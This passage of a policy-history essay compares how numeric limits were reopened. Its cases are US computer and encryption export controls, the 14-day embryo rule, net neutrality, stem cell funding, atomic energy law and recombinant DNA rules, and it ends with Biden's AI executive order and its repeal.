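| 1992 | George H. W. Bush | 195 (the definition of a supercomputer) |
| February 1994 | Clinton | 1,500 (the same definition); 260 for sales to Russia and China without a licence |
| January 1996 | Clinton | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| July 1999 | Clinton | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military |
| February 2000 | Clinton | 20,000 civilian, 12,500 military |
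| August 2000 | Clinton | 28,000 for both |
| January 2001 | Clinton | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | George W. Bush | 190,000 |
| February 2006 | George W. Bush | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new unit |

In *Export Controls* (2002), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted seven revisions to the performance limit for computer exports from 1993 to January 2002, which together raised it nearly a thousandfold. Clinton made six of the seven, and five of those changed limits he had set himself. In his *Statement on Export Controls on High-Performance Computers and Semiconductors* (1999), he explained that ordinary business computers would "soon exceed the limits that I established" in 1996. A change of president can't explain those five revisions. It could explain the first, when Clinton replaced George H. W. Bush's limit, and the last, when George W.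 Bush replaced Clinton's, but the younger Bush also raised the limit, as Clinton had.

In his 1999 statement, Clinton also told his advisers to recommend updates every six months, and the limits rose three more times at intervals of five to seven months. Technical change may be why the limits needed raising, but the schedule probably explains the timing.

By a rough calculation, faster chips can account for only part of the rise in the limits. Chips at the time doubled in performance about every 18 months, which gives a 16-fold gain from January 1996 to January 2002. The limit for civilian buyers rose 27-fold over the same period, which is reasonably close given that manufacturers were also putting more processors into each machine. However, the limit for Russia and China had already risen 27-fold between February 1994 and January 1996, from 260 to 7,000, while chips improved only about 2.4-fold,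 so something else must explain most of that earlier rise.

### The Cold War and the lobbyists

The end of the Cold War is an obvious possible reason for the looser controls on computer exports. The Western allies had coordinated their export controls since 1949 through a committee called CoCom, which broke up in 1994. The Commerce Department told GAO that the 1996 policy replaced "a relic of the Cold War" (GAO, *Export Controls*, 1998). *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998) argues that advocates of trade beat advocates of non-proliferation in 1993 and 1995 partly because there was no urgent threat.

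The old limits were also very low by then. Until September 1993 companies needed a licence to export any computer above 12.5 MTOPS, about the power of a $1,000 home computer, according to HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993). So part of the early rise made up for years of technical change in which Cold War caution had kept the limits low. But the end of the Cold War was a single event, and it does little to explain why a president raised his own limit in 1999 and then three more times in the next 18 months.

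Lobbying could explain the changes in both periods. HPC Select News reported that the levels announced in September 1993 were "precisely the levels that industry lobbyists had sought" in six weeks of meetings. Ed McCracken, the chairman of Silicon Graphics, raised the subject with Clinton over lunch, and the president sent his aides a note telling them to be bolder. At a U.S. Senate hearing on the controls, a speaker recalled that Clinton had come into office promising to loosen them and had repeated the promise in a letter to McCracken that month. Before the 1999 rise, executives from Sun, IBM and Hewlett-Packard wrote to praise Clinton's changes of 1993 and 1996 and ask for more, according to the trade association CCIA. GAO found that the 2002 revision began with a letter from another industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports.

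But the lobbyists had more to complain about each year because their products kept getting faster. Johnston notes that when the government set the 195 MTOPS threshold, makers of workstations (powerful desktop machines for engineers) could not reach it. By 1993 they could, and the controls began to restrict their sales. Advances in capability gave a new group of companies a reason to lobby, and lobbying then affected how far and how fast the limit moved.

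Other governments could slow the loosening of export limits. In 1993 the Clinton administration wanted to set the definition of a supercomputer at 2,000 MTOPS, but the 1994 rule set it at 1,500. Johnston attributes the lower figure to the US arms control agency. McLoughlin and Fergusson say that Japan, the other big manufacturer, objected to 2,000. The rule supports them, since it describes 1,500 as the level agreed with America's partner and 2,000 as the level the United States was still seeking. Japanese officials preferred a lower threshold even though they were looking at the same machines as the Americans.

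### What GAO found

GAO reviewed these decisions repeatedly and criticized them nearly every time. The 1996 limits relied heavily on a Stanford University study, which concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable and that those of 7,000 would be by 1997. GAO found no empirical evidence or analysis behind that conclusion. Officials also couldn't explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 if computers below 4,000 couldn't be controlled.

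Foreign supply was weaker than the companies implied. GAO reported in 1998 that subsidiaries of American firms dominated overseas sales and that Tier 3 countries could not readily get machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions. One US official believed that Russia had never built a computer faster than that. A year later, GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) found that the president's justification for that summer's rise again implied more foreign supply than the evidence supported. (The Commerce Department thought GAO was asking the wrong question, because in a global market a machine can reach a buyer from almost anywhere, whoever made it.)

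The 2002 revision is the clearest example. The president's report predicted that ten named companies would be selling servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors early that year, and such a server would come close to 190,000 MTOPS. GAO contacted all ten that spring and found that only Unisys was making them. Commerce officials said they had done no formal study of foreign availability because industry had made its case informally. The revision therefore rested on a forecast from the companies that wanted to sell the machines.

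*Clusters*, groups of ordinary computers linked to work as one, provided a stronger case for raising the limits. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that people had built clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS from parts that needed no licence, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. One of the clusters it pictures was at a research centre in India, a Tier 3 country. Government laboratory experts warned GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, and a Defense Department analysis in 2001 concluded that they didn't match a purpose-built machine. Still, foreigners could now build clusters without American permission, so the case for raising the limits didn't depend on exaggeration by lobbyists.

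### A scandal, and then a new unit

Not every reopening loosened the controls. In February 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister boasted that his ministry had bought American high-performance computers for Chelyabinsk-70, a nuclear weapons laboratory. McCracken's Silicon Graphics, which sold the computers, said it had believed they were for environmental science. Johnston puts their capability at about 4,500 MTOPS, above the limit of 2,000 for military buyers.

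That November Congress required exporters to give notice of any sale above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country, and gave officials ten days to object. Before raising that threshold, the president had to justify the increase in a report and then wait six months. An incident prompted the tightening, not a change of government. Republicans had controlled Congress since 1995, and Clinton was still president. The 1996 rules had helped make the incident possible by leaving exporters to judge whether a buyer was civilian.

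Congress shortened the wait to 60 days in 2000. In January 2001, ten days before he left office, Clinton urged the repeal of the 1997 requirements. He said he supported ending the computer controls but was keeping them because the law required him to. In 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the requirements.

By then few experts defended the unit. Most cheap processors had gained circuits for sound and video that did short operations very quickly, and the formula counted those operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security admitted in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) that this could overstate a machine's scientific power by up to a factor of two. The formula also rated racks of cheap processors as equal to *vector* supercomputers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and matter more for weapons work.

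The new unit counts only 64-bit calculations of the kind scientists use, and multiplies the result by 0.9 for vector machines and by 0.3 for most other machines. A limit of 0.75 therefore allows most machines 2.5 trillion calculations a second, but vector machines only 0.83 trillion. The bureau set the limit with Chinese clusters in mind, because they were already on the public list of the world's 500 fastest computers.

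GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold Does Not Fully* (2006) again criticizes the government's justification, because officials couldn't document how they had arrived at 0.75. Of the 29 computers that had required licences with extensive conditions since 2002, 28 could now have gone to China or Russia without a licence. The Obama administration raised the limit again after sending Congress a report in February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

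Advances in capability were probably the main reason the limits were raised from 1999 onwards. Before 1996, the end of the Cold War mattered at least as much. Changes of government had very little effect, while lobbying had an influence throughout, mostly on when the limits were raised and by how much.

### Encryption and the length of a key

The same administration loosened its limits on encryption during those years. A cipher scrambles a message with a secret number called a key, and anyone who tries every possible key will eventually read the message. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about a trillion, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition. The government readily approved mass-market software for export only if the keys were 40 bits or shorter, which US intelligence agencies could presumably search.

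In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a different solution for telephones, called the Clipper chip. It used an 80-bit key, but two government agencies would each hold half of the information needed to unlock it, and the police could get both halves with legal authority. A year later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could forge the block of data that gave the police their access and still have the strong encryption. Hardly anyone wanted the chip anyway, and by 1996 the administration was asking companies to arrange their own way of recovering keys for the police. Clipper was a failure of implementation. The officials who had proposed it dropped it themselves, so a change of government was not responsible. Nor was an advance in capability, because the flaw Blaze found had been there from the beginning.

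The administration then loosened the export limits in three steps. In October 1996, five weeks before the presidential election, Vice President Al Gore announced that companies could export 56-bit products for two years, provided they promised to build in key recovery. In September 1998 the administration dropped that condition for 56-bit products and allowed longer keys for banks and some other industries. In September 1999 it announced that most customers abroad could buy products with keys of any length once officials had reviewed them, and the new rule followed in January 2000.

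Code-breaking was improving quickly in those years. The usual 56-bit cipher was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government had adopted in 1977. In June 1997 volunteers using thousands of computers linked over the internet found a DES key after months of searching. In July 1998 the digital rights group EFF found one in 56 hours with a machine that had cost less than $250,000. The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second. At that rate, trying all 7.2 × 10^16 keys would have taken about nine days, but it found the right one after trying about a quarter of them. It could have tried every 40-bit key in 12 seconds.

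There is only weak evidence that the EFF machine led to the relaxation announced two months later. The machine can't have caused the 1996 relaxation, which came first. By September 1998 the two-year permission for 56-bit exports had only three months left to run, so officials had to decide something whatever EFF had built. The machine may have made it easier for the government to release 56-bit products, since an intelligence agency would worry less about exports of a cipher that anyone with $250,000 could break. But it may also have reduced demand for those products, since a foreign bank that saw DES broken would want a longer key.

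Foreign supply was a much stronger argument against export controls on encryption than it had been for supercomputers. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999, at least 167 of which used strong ciphers. Copying software costs almost nothing, and the mathematics was in textbooks. American export limits therefore did less each year to keep strong encryption from foreigners, and mostly reduced American companies' sales. Those sales were becoming more valuable because shops and banks needed encryption to move onto the internet. By 1999 more than half the members of the House, from both parties, had cosponsored a bill to loosen the controls.

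The courts added pressure but decided little. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to publish an encryption program, and in May 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed that the export rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. In September the administration announced its final relaxation of the rules, and two weeks later the full court withdrew the panel's ruling to rehear the case. Officials may well have been trying to avoid a defeat, but they had some prospect of winning, because another plaintiff had already lost a similar case.

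Faster code-breaking explains why the 40-bit limit could not last, since a key that short no longer protected credit cards. But if code-breaking had been the only pressure, the government could have kept raising the limit, as it did with computers. Commerce and foreign supply were probably why it stopped limiting key length for most buyers, with Congress and the courts making delay riskier. The same president was in office from Clipper to the last relaxation, so an earlier change of president cannot explain the shift. Fear of a future election is harder to rule out, because Gore was running for president in 1999 and wanted the technology industry's support.

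### Fourteen days

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by IVF, was born in England in 1978. IVF allowed human embryos to exist in a laboratory, and the British government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock what scientists should be allowed to do with them. The Warnock report of 1984 recommended that nobody keep an embryo alive outside the body for more than 14 days after fertilisation. At about day 15, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears and marks where the body's axis will be. Until around that time, an embryo can still split into twins, so some people argue that it is not yet an individual.

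Parliament put the limit into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. The Act forbids keeping an embryo once the primitive streak has appeared, and treats this as happening no later than the end of 14 days, not counting any time the embryo is frozen. Several other countries adopted the same 14-day limit.

In 1990, embryos in culture generally failed after about a week, when they would normally have implanted in the womb, so the 14-day limit prohibited something that scientists could not do. This suggests the hypothesis that a limit goes unchallenged until somebody can reach it.

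The history supports most of this. Parliament substantially revised the Act in 2008, under a Labour government that had not made the original law. Scientists had learned to clone embryos and wanted to put human genetic material into animal eggs, and the revised Act dealt with both. Parliament could have changed any part of the law, but it changed the provisions that new techniques had overtaken and kept the 14-day limit.

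Then in May 2016 two teams, led by Ali Brivanlou at Rockefeller University in New York and Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz at Cambridge, reported that they had grown human embryos to day 12 or 13. They stopped because of the 14-day limit. *Nature*, which published Brivanlou's paper, ran an article alongside it in which Insoo Hyun, Amy Wilkerson and Josephine Johnston called for revisiting the rule. In 2019 researchers in China grew monkey embryos to about day 20, which made it seem likely that human embryos could also grow past day 14.

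The hypothesis needs one correction, because the lack of technique held back only people who wanted a longer limit. Until 2016 they could not have used the extra time. Enoch Powell, an MP who opposed all research on human embryos, introduced a bill to ban it in 1985. The Commons backed the bill by 238 votes to 66 at its second reading, but it ran out of parliamentary time. Powell and his supporters objected to the research however long an embryo could survive in a dish, so they had no reason to wait for better technique.

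The first body to change its position was the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories and journals follow. Its 2016 guidelines prohibited embryo research beyond 14 days. The 2021 version took this research off the prohibited list and called for public discussion in each country. Where the public and the law supported culturing embryos for longer, the society said, a specialist committee could weigh individual projects.

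Official proposals followed in 2023, when the Health Council of the Netherlands advised extending the limit to 28 days. Britain's fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, recommended the same in November 2024. It had begun work on reforming the law under a Conservative government and made this recommendation under a Labour one. Bodies in two countries with different election calendars had proposed the same limit within about a year, which points to a common cause, although the British regulator could read the Dutch advice and both could read the 2021 guidelines. The choice of 28 days is also partly practical, because researchers can study later stages in tissue donated after abortions but have very little material from the third and fourth weeks.

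Only Parliament can change the limit in the 1990 Act, so the authority's recommendation did not alter what British scientists may do. Advances in capability seem to have reopened the question here, but slowly, since even the recommendation came eight years after the experiments of 2016.

Scientists have found a way round the limit that nobody planned for in 1984, by growing stem cells into structures that resemble embryos without using an egg or sperm. In 2023 a team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel described one that looked much like a 14-day embryo. The 1990 Act counts its 14 days from the start of an embryo's creation, and it is doubtful that these structures count as embryos under the Act. Raising the limit to 28 days would not settle whether the Act covers them.

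### How much the number mattered

In all three episodes, the people who demanded a higher limit were those the old one had begun to hold back, namely computer makers, software companies and embryologists. The only clear tightening, in 1997, followed a scandal. This pattern fits the earlier suggestion that a rule is reopened soonest when it burdens someone with the means to complain.

The new techniques could undermine the argument for the computer and encryption limits, but not the argument for the embryo limit. The first two limits rested on claims about what foreigners could get elsewhere, which better and cheaper technology could make false. Warnock's committee chose 14 days for moral reasons, and growing an embryo for 13 days does not refute them. It only means that the rule now prevents research that scientists could otherwise do. Someone who accepted the moral argument in 1990 can consistently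 accept it today, which may be part of the reason this limit has lasted longest.

A number makes it easy to see when a limit has started to bind. A computer maker knew its next server's score before the server went on sale, and the 2016 teams knew which day they had to stop. It also gives reformers something small to ask for, since they can propose 28 instead of 14 without reopening the rest of the law. (The training-compute thresholds in AI laws have this feature too, and so do performance limits on exports of AI chips.)

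A change that is easy to request may still be hard to make. The limit on computer exports rose seven times in eight years because a president could raise it by regulation, whereas the 14-day limit on embryo research is set by statute. But computers also improved every year, while embryo culture improved in one or two jumps, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to legal form.

Raising the limit on computer exports was easier than replacing MTOPS, the unit in which it was measured. The Stanford study had already called MTOPS a poor basis for export controls in 1995, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, and GAO called it outdated and invalid in 2000. Officials kept raising the limit in MTOPS until 2002 and did not replace the unit until 2006. They needed only a forecast of what would soon be on sale to raise the limit, while replacing the unit required a government review, a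 new formula and the agreement of 40 countries.

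## Net neutrality, stem cells, atomic energy and gene splicing: turnover and mixed causes

Clinton revised his own limits on computer exports five times, with no change of government. American net neutrality rules have a very different history. Net neutrality is the idea that companies selling internet access should carry all lawful traffic alike, without blocking or slowing any of it or charging websites for faster delivery. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has decided whether to require it. The president picks the FCC's five members, subject to Senate approval, and no more than three can come from one party.

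### Net neutrality

The net neutrality fight is over which legal category broadband belongs in. Under the Communications Act, a company that merely carries its customers' data offers a *telecommunications service*, and the FCC can regulate it somewhat like a phone company. A company that gives people the means to store, retrieve and process information offers an *information service*, over which the FCC has little power. A federal appeals court has held that the FCC can't impose net neutrality unless broadband is in the telecommunications category, as the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) explains.

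In February 2015 the FCC classified broadband as a telecommunications service and banned blocking, throttling and paid fast lanes. In December 2017 it reversed the classification and dropped the bans, and in April 2024 it restored both. All three votes were 3–2. Democrats supplied the majority in 2015, as Fortune (2015) reported, and again in 2024. Republicans passed the 2017 repeal on a party-line vote, according to Reason.

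The policy changed because the majority on the commission changed. Five commissioners voted on more than one of these decisions, and none switched sides. For example, Jessica Rosenworcel dissented from the repeal and Brendan Carr approved it (FCC, 2017). In the 2024 decision, Rosenworcel, by then the chair, voted in favor and Carr dissented (FCC, 2024).

The timing followed control of the commission even more closely than control of the White House. President Biden took office in January 2021, but a vacant seat left the FCC split 2–2 until the Senate confirmed a third Democrat, Anna Gomez, in September 2023. That month, Rosenworcel announced her plan to restore the rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Revives Net Neutrality to Establish Authority Over Internet* (2024).

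The 2015 decision fits less well, because Democrats had controlled the FCC since 2009. They had already adopted net neutrality rules in 2010, and an appeals court struck most of them down in January 2014. The earlier change of government explains why the FCC wanted such rules, but the agency had to start again because of the court ruling.

In *Protecting and Promoting the Open Internet* (2015), the FCC's majority said it was putting strong rules in place "once and for all". It also argued that technology had changed since 2002, when the FCC first classed cable internet as an information service. In 2002, many customers used a home page supplied by their provider. By 2015 they mostly wanted a connection to other companies' services. The number of devices with fast LTE mobile connections had grown from about 70,000 at the end of 2010 to more than 127 million. Most traffic was now video, which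 competed with the television that many internet providers also sold.

Less than three years later, a Republican majority at the FCC examined much the same network and concluded in *Restoring Internet Freedom* (2018) that the "basic nature" of internet service had "remained the same" since 2005. The trade association USTelecom (2017) had argued the previous summer that the "purported change in circumstances" had little basis in fact.

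Networks improved steadily between 2015 and 2024, but a steady trend can't by itself explain repeated reversals of a rule. The European Union, where networks carry much the same content over much the same equipment, adopted net neutrality rules in November 2015 and kept them while the United States reversed itself twice. The 2015 US classification didn't depend on new technology either. Justice Antonin Scalia had argued in a 2005 dissent that cable companies were already selling transmission, just as a pizzeria that brings pizza to the door is offering delivery.

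In 2024 the FCC's majority relied less on changes in the network. Rosenworcel (2024), in *Statement of Chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel*, argued that the pandemic had made broadband essential, and that the FCC could neither collect proper data on outages nor keep Chinese state-linked carriers out of the broadband market. She also blamed "the last FCC" eight times in three pages. Most of the concerns she raised would have been equally good reasons in 2021, when her side lacked the votes.

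A change in legal doctrine then stopped the reversals. Since *Chevron* (1984), courts had accepted any reasonable agency reading of an unclear statute, and on that basis one appeals court upheld both the 2015 rules and their repeal. The Supreme Court abandoned this doctrine in June 2024, two months after the FCC's latest vote. Three appeals judges on the Sixth Circuit decided for themselves, in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), that broadband is an information service, and wrote that they could now "end the FCC's vacillations".

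The restored rules never took effect, because the court had suspended them in August 2024. FCC staff deleted them from the federal code a year later, as the FCC's *Delete, Delete, Delete* (2025) records. The day the notice appeared, four groups that had defended the rules said they would not appeal to the Supreme Court, according to Free Press' *Public-Interest Groups Decline to Seek Supreme Court Review of FCC Open Internet* (2025).

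Turnover partly explains even this ending, since Trump had appointed three of the six justices who overruled *Chevron*. But there is also good support here for the institutional view. While judges deferred to the agency, three votes at the FCC were enough to reverse national policy. A future Democratic majority there would probably need Congress to change the statute. States can still act, and Rosenworcel counted nearly a dozen that had adopted net neutrality policies after the 2017 repeal, so providers were following such rules anyway.

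### Stem cells

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, and scientists usually obtain them by destroying embryos a few days old. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. Congress already barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos, but in 2000, under Clinton, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) decided it could fund research on the cells if someone else had paid to extract them. George W. Bush put that plan on hold shortly after taking office, according to California Healthline's *Bush OKs Partial Federal Funding for Stem Cell Research*.

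On 9 August 2001 Bush announced that federal money could fund research only on embryonic stem cell lines that already existed. A line is a population of cells, descended from one embryo, that keeps dividing in the laboratory. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001) puts the number of existing lines at more than 60 and quotes his reasoning that for these lines "the life and death decision has already been made".

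Bush's policy allowed less than Clinton's plan would have, but more than had happened in practice, because NIH had not yet funded anything under that plan. Five years later, the White House could therefore present Bush as the first president to fund the research.

Only about 20 of the lines were usable, and researchers had grown most of them on layers of mouse cells, which made them a poor basis for treatments. Laboratories with private or foreign money were soon making better ones. In 2006 a Republican Congress voted to fund research on newer lines, and Bush used the first veto of his presidency to block the bill. He vetoed a similar bill from a Democratic Congress in 2007. Better technique had therefore helped to reopen the question before any change of party, but the policy stayed in place because Bush was still president.

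In November 2007, Thomson's group and Shinya Yamanaka's group in Kyoto reported that they had turned ordinary human skin cells into cells that behave much like embryonic ones. Making these *induced pluripotent stem cells* did not require destroying an embryo. Opponents of embryo research said that there was now no need for it. Researchers answered that they needed embryonic cells as a standard for judging the new ones. Both sides kept their positions and Bush kept his limits, which suggests that the dispute was not mainly about what scientists could do.

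President Obama removed Bush's restrictions on federal funding for embryonic stem cell research by executive order on 9 March 2009, seven weeks after taking office, and NIH issued new guidelines that July. The change of president mattered more than the change of party, since John McCain, the Republican whom Obama had beaten, had voted for both bills to loosen the restrictions that Bush vetoed.

After 2009 the policy stopped changing with elections for a while. Trump's first administration restricted research on fetal tissue but left the rules on embryonic stem cells in place. The induced cells may have made the dispute less urgent, in which case an advance in capability made a reopening less likely. Another possible explanation is that Francis Collins, whom Obama had appointed to run NIH, stayed on under Trump.

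In January 2026, a year into Trump's second term, NIH stopped approving new embryonic stem cell lines for funding and asked for public comments on relying less on embryonic cells (*NIH Pause on New Submissions to the NIH Human Embryonic Stem Cell Registry*, 2026). The 503 lines it had already approved remain eligible (AABB, *NIH Pauses New hESC Registry Submissions, Seeks Input on Alternative Biotechnologies*, 2026). In its press release, the agency gave technology as the reason and named induced cells among the possible replacements (NIH, 2026).

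That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because induced cells had existed for almost ten years when Trump first took office, and his first administration did nothing about them. The reactions also followed the old division. Louttit (2026), in *Public Comment*, applauded the re-evaluation on behalf of the Charlotte Lozier Institute, which opposes abortion. A federation of biology societies asked NIH to lift the pause (Randolph, 2026, *FASEB Comments on NIH RFI on hESC Utility*). The International Society for Stem Cell Research told NIH that there was no scientific or ethical basis for relying less on embryonic cells, according to the Progress Educational Trust. The new officials are more likely to have been the trigger, and they had a much better argument than Bush had in 2001 because of the technology. A sincere reassessment is still possible, because by 2026 scientists had become far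 better at making and using induced cells.

### The Atomic Energy Acts

President Truman signed the first Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It gave a civilian Atomic Energy Commission a monopoly on fissionable material (the fuel for bombs and reactors) and on the plants that produced it. It also cut off the exchange of atomic information with other countries, including Britain and Canada, which had helped to build the bomb.

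The drafters wrote in the opening section that any such law would be "subject to revision from time to time". They also told the commission to report to the president once a civilian use became practical, so that Congress could consider further legislation. This was close to a review clause, except that a technical advance, rather than a date, would trigger it.

The Act rested on two premises that were failing by 1952. The first was that the United States knew things about atomic weapons that no other country did, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949 and Britain tested one in October 1952. The second was that commercial atomic power was a long way off. In December 1951 an experimental reactor in Idaho produced enough electricity to light four bulbs, and companies began to ask when they would be allowed to own reactors.

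In November 1952 the Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. President Eisenhower proposed international cooperation on civilian atomic energy in December 1953, asked Congress to revise the Act the following February, and signed its replacement on 30 August 1954. The new Act allowed companies to own reactors under licence and the government to share information with other countries under formal agreements.

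The reopening had probably begun before the election. In October 1951, while Truman was still president, the Democratic Congress amended the Act to allow limited exchanges with other countries. That same year the commission invited groups of companies to study whether they could build power reactors. These steps pass the same-government test, but they were small compared with the changes in 1954.

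The election's influence is clearer in the direction of the change. In July 1954 a group of senators, mostly Democrats, held up the bill for nearly two weeks, largely because they feared it would hand private utilities a technology that taxpayers had paid for. If the Democrats had won in 1952, they would probably have revised the Act too, but they might have kept more reactors in public hands. The technology did not require private ownership, since Britain's Conservative government also reorganised its atomic programme in 1954 and kept the reactors publicly owned.

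Britain is less useful for identifying the trigger because it had also changed government recently, in October 1951. Comparing countries can't separate the effects of two causes when both occur in each country at about the same time.

Both technical advances and the election mattered in the American case. Without the technical advances, Eisenhower would have had no civilian industry to license and much less reason to share information with allies. Even so, the capability was partly a forecast, since no reactor in 1954 was close to competing with coal. The 1951 amendment suggests that more revision was coming even without the election, but not when or how much. In the model of the reopening rate, 1953 and 1954 therefore belong in the row for both causes. To separate their effects, a researcher would need to know what would have happened in 1954 if Truman's party had still been in power.

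### Gene splicing after Asilomar

In the early 1970s scientists in California learned to join DNA from different species, producing *recombinant DNA*, and to make bacteria copy it. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the modified bacteria escaped. In 1974 Berg and other leading scientists called for a voluntary halt to some experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to work out how to resume them.

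NIH issued guidelines for gene-splicing experiments on 23 June 1976. They banned several kinds of experiment and sorted the rest into four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory (P1) to the sealed facilities used for the deadliest germs (P4). Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. NIH relaxed the guidelines in December 1978 and again in January 1980, and by 1982 most experiments needed little more than ordinary good practice.

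Jimmy Carter replaced Gerald Ford in January 1977, between the guidelines and their relaxation, but the change of government explains very little of the relaxation. Carter's officials backed a bill that year to extend the controls to industry, so the new administration initially wanted more regulation. The same NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, issued the 1976 guidelines and approved the relaxations of 1978 and 1980. In Britain, official advisers published a plan for a less restrictive system in November 1978, under a Labour government that had been in office since 1974.

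Capability change is a better candidate. In 1977 scientists got bacteria to make a human hormone, and in 1978 they did the same with insulin. Strict rules were now holding up research with obvious medical and commercial value, which gave universities and new companies a reason to lobby. But none of this made the experiments look safer. If scientists had still believed in 1978 that an escaped bacterium might spread cancer, more powerful techniques would have been a reason for more caution.

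Their estimate of the danger did fall. In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to discuss K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used. Their chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, told Fredrickson they agreed that inserting DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic germ. Scientists had been growing the strain in laboratories since the 1920s, and it had lost much of its ability to live in the gut. That was already true at the time of the Asilomar meeting, but few of the molecular biologists there knew much about gut infections. The bacterium and the technique had not changed, so this counts as new evidence about risk, not a change in capability.

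Two NIH scientists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, then led a test of something close to the worst case. Their team put the DNA of a virus that causes tumours in mice into *E. coli* and gave the living bacteria to mice, which did not catch the virus. The team published the experiment in March 1979, three months after the first relaxation of the rules. People often cite it as the reason for the looser rules, but it fits the 1980 revision much better than the first relaxation, although Fredrickson may have heard early results because his own agency ran the experiment.

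The historian Susan Wright doubts that the evidence was decisive. In *Molecular Politics* (1994) she argues that scientists wanted to escape outside control, and that they made more of the Falmouth meeting than it justified. An assurance about epidemics does not show that altered bacteria are harmless to the person handling them. She is probably right that self-interest affected how fast the rules loosened. But it does not easily explain why scientists changed their minds, because many of them had asked for restrictions in 1974, when they were just as keen to do the experiments. By 1977, though, the threat of legislation had also given them a new reason to play down the danger. New evidence about risk still seems the best single explanation, and clearly a better one than turnover.

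### Seven episodes compared

| Episode | Main trigger | Direction | Turnover | Confidence about the trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer exports, 1992–2006 | Faster computers, with lobbying; before 1996, also the end of the Cold War | Looser, apart from 1997 | Absent for most revisions | High from 1999, medium before |
| Encryption exports, 1996–2000 | Commerce and foreign supply, with faster code-breaking | Looser | Absent | Medium |
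| 14-day embryo rule, 2016–2024 | Better embryo culture | Proposals to loosen; British law unchanged | Present in Britain, with little effect | Medium |
| Net neutrality, 2015–2025 | Control of the FCC in 2017 and 2024; courts in 2015 and 2025 | Tighter, looser, tighter, then struck down | Present for 2017 and 2024 | High |
| Stem cell funding, 2001–2026 | New presidents in 2001 and 2009; probably new officials in 2026 | Limited, loosened, then partly paused | Present each time | High for 2001 and 2009, low for 2026 |
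| Atomic energy, 1946–1954 | Both | Looser, with private ownership | Present | Low |
| Recombinant DNA, 1976–1982 | New evidence about risk | Looser | Present, but initially favouring tighter rules | Medium |

Turnover was clearly the main trigger only for net neutrality and stem cell funding. In both cases, incoming officials already disagreed with their predecessors, about how far to regulate business for net neutrality and about what an embryo is owed for stem cells, and very few people had to agree before the policy changed. Each side drew new arguments from new technology, but hardly anyone switched sides because of it.

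But a new government won't necessarily reverse a policy just because the procedure is easy. In January 2001 George W. Bush inherited Clinton's plan for stem cell funding and his limits on computer exports, and could change either without a new law. He disagreed with Clinton about embryos, but hardly at all about how fast a computer Russia should be able to buy. Within a year he had replaced the funding plan with his own limits, and had continued Clinton's loosening of the export rules by more than doubling the computer limit.

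Advances in capability had the most effect where officials had based a number or category on a factual premise and the main parties had no long-standing disagreement about it. These rules mostly moved in one direction, whichever party was in office. Regular reversals point to changes of government as the cause, while movement in one direction under several governments points to capability or evidence, although sustained lobbying could produce the same pattern.

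These episodes don't show how often either cause reopens settlements. Six of the seven are American, and all seven were included because somebody reopened the rule or tried to. The tally also depends on whether episodes or decisions are counted. Capability and turnover account for roughly the same number of episodes, but the seven increases in the limit on computer exports alone outnumber the five changes to net neutrality and stem cell funding that turnover probably triggered.

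A rate of reopening would also have to count periods without change, such as Trump's first term, when embryonic stem cell funding policy stayed as Obama had left it. That term is included here only because other presidents had changed the same policy.

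## United States AI policy from 2023 to 2026

Unlike Obama's stem cell policy, President Biden's main order on AI did not survive its first day under Donald Trump.

### Biden's order and its repeal

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covers immigration, civil rights and much else. The most important provisions for frontier developers relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations, how they were guarding it against theft, and how it had performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

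Companies had to report to the government on new models, but they did not need its approval. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI within hours of his inauguration on 20 January 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he did so in "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", an order that cancelled nearly 80 of Biden's orders and memoranda. The Republican platform had promised in July 2024 to repeal the AI order. This is probably close to the strongest evidence researchers will find that a change of government, rather than an advance in capability, reopened a settlement.

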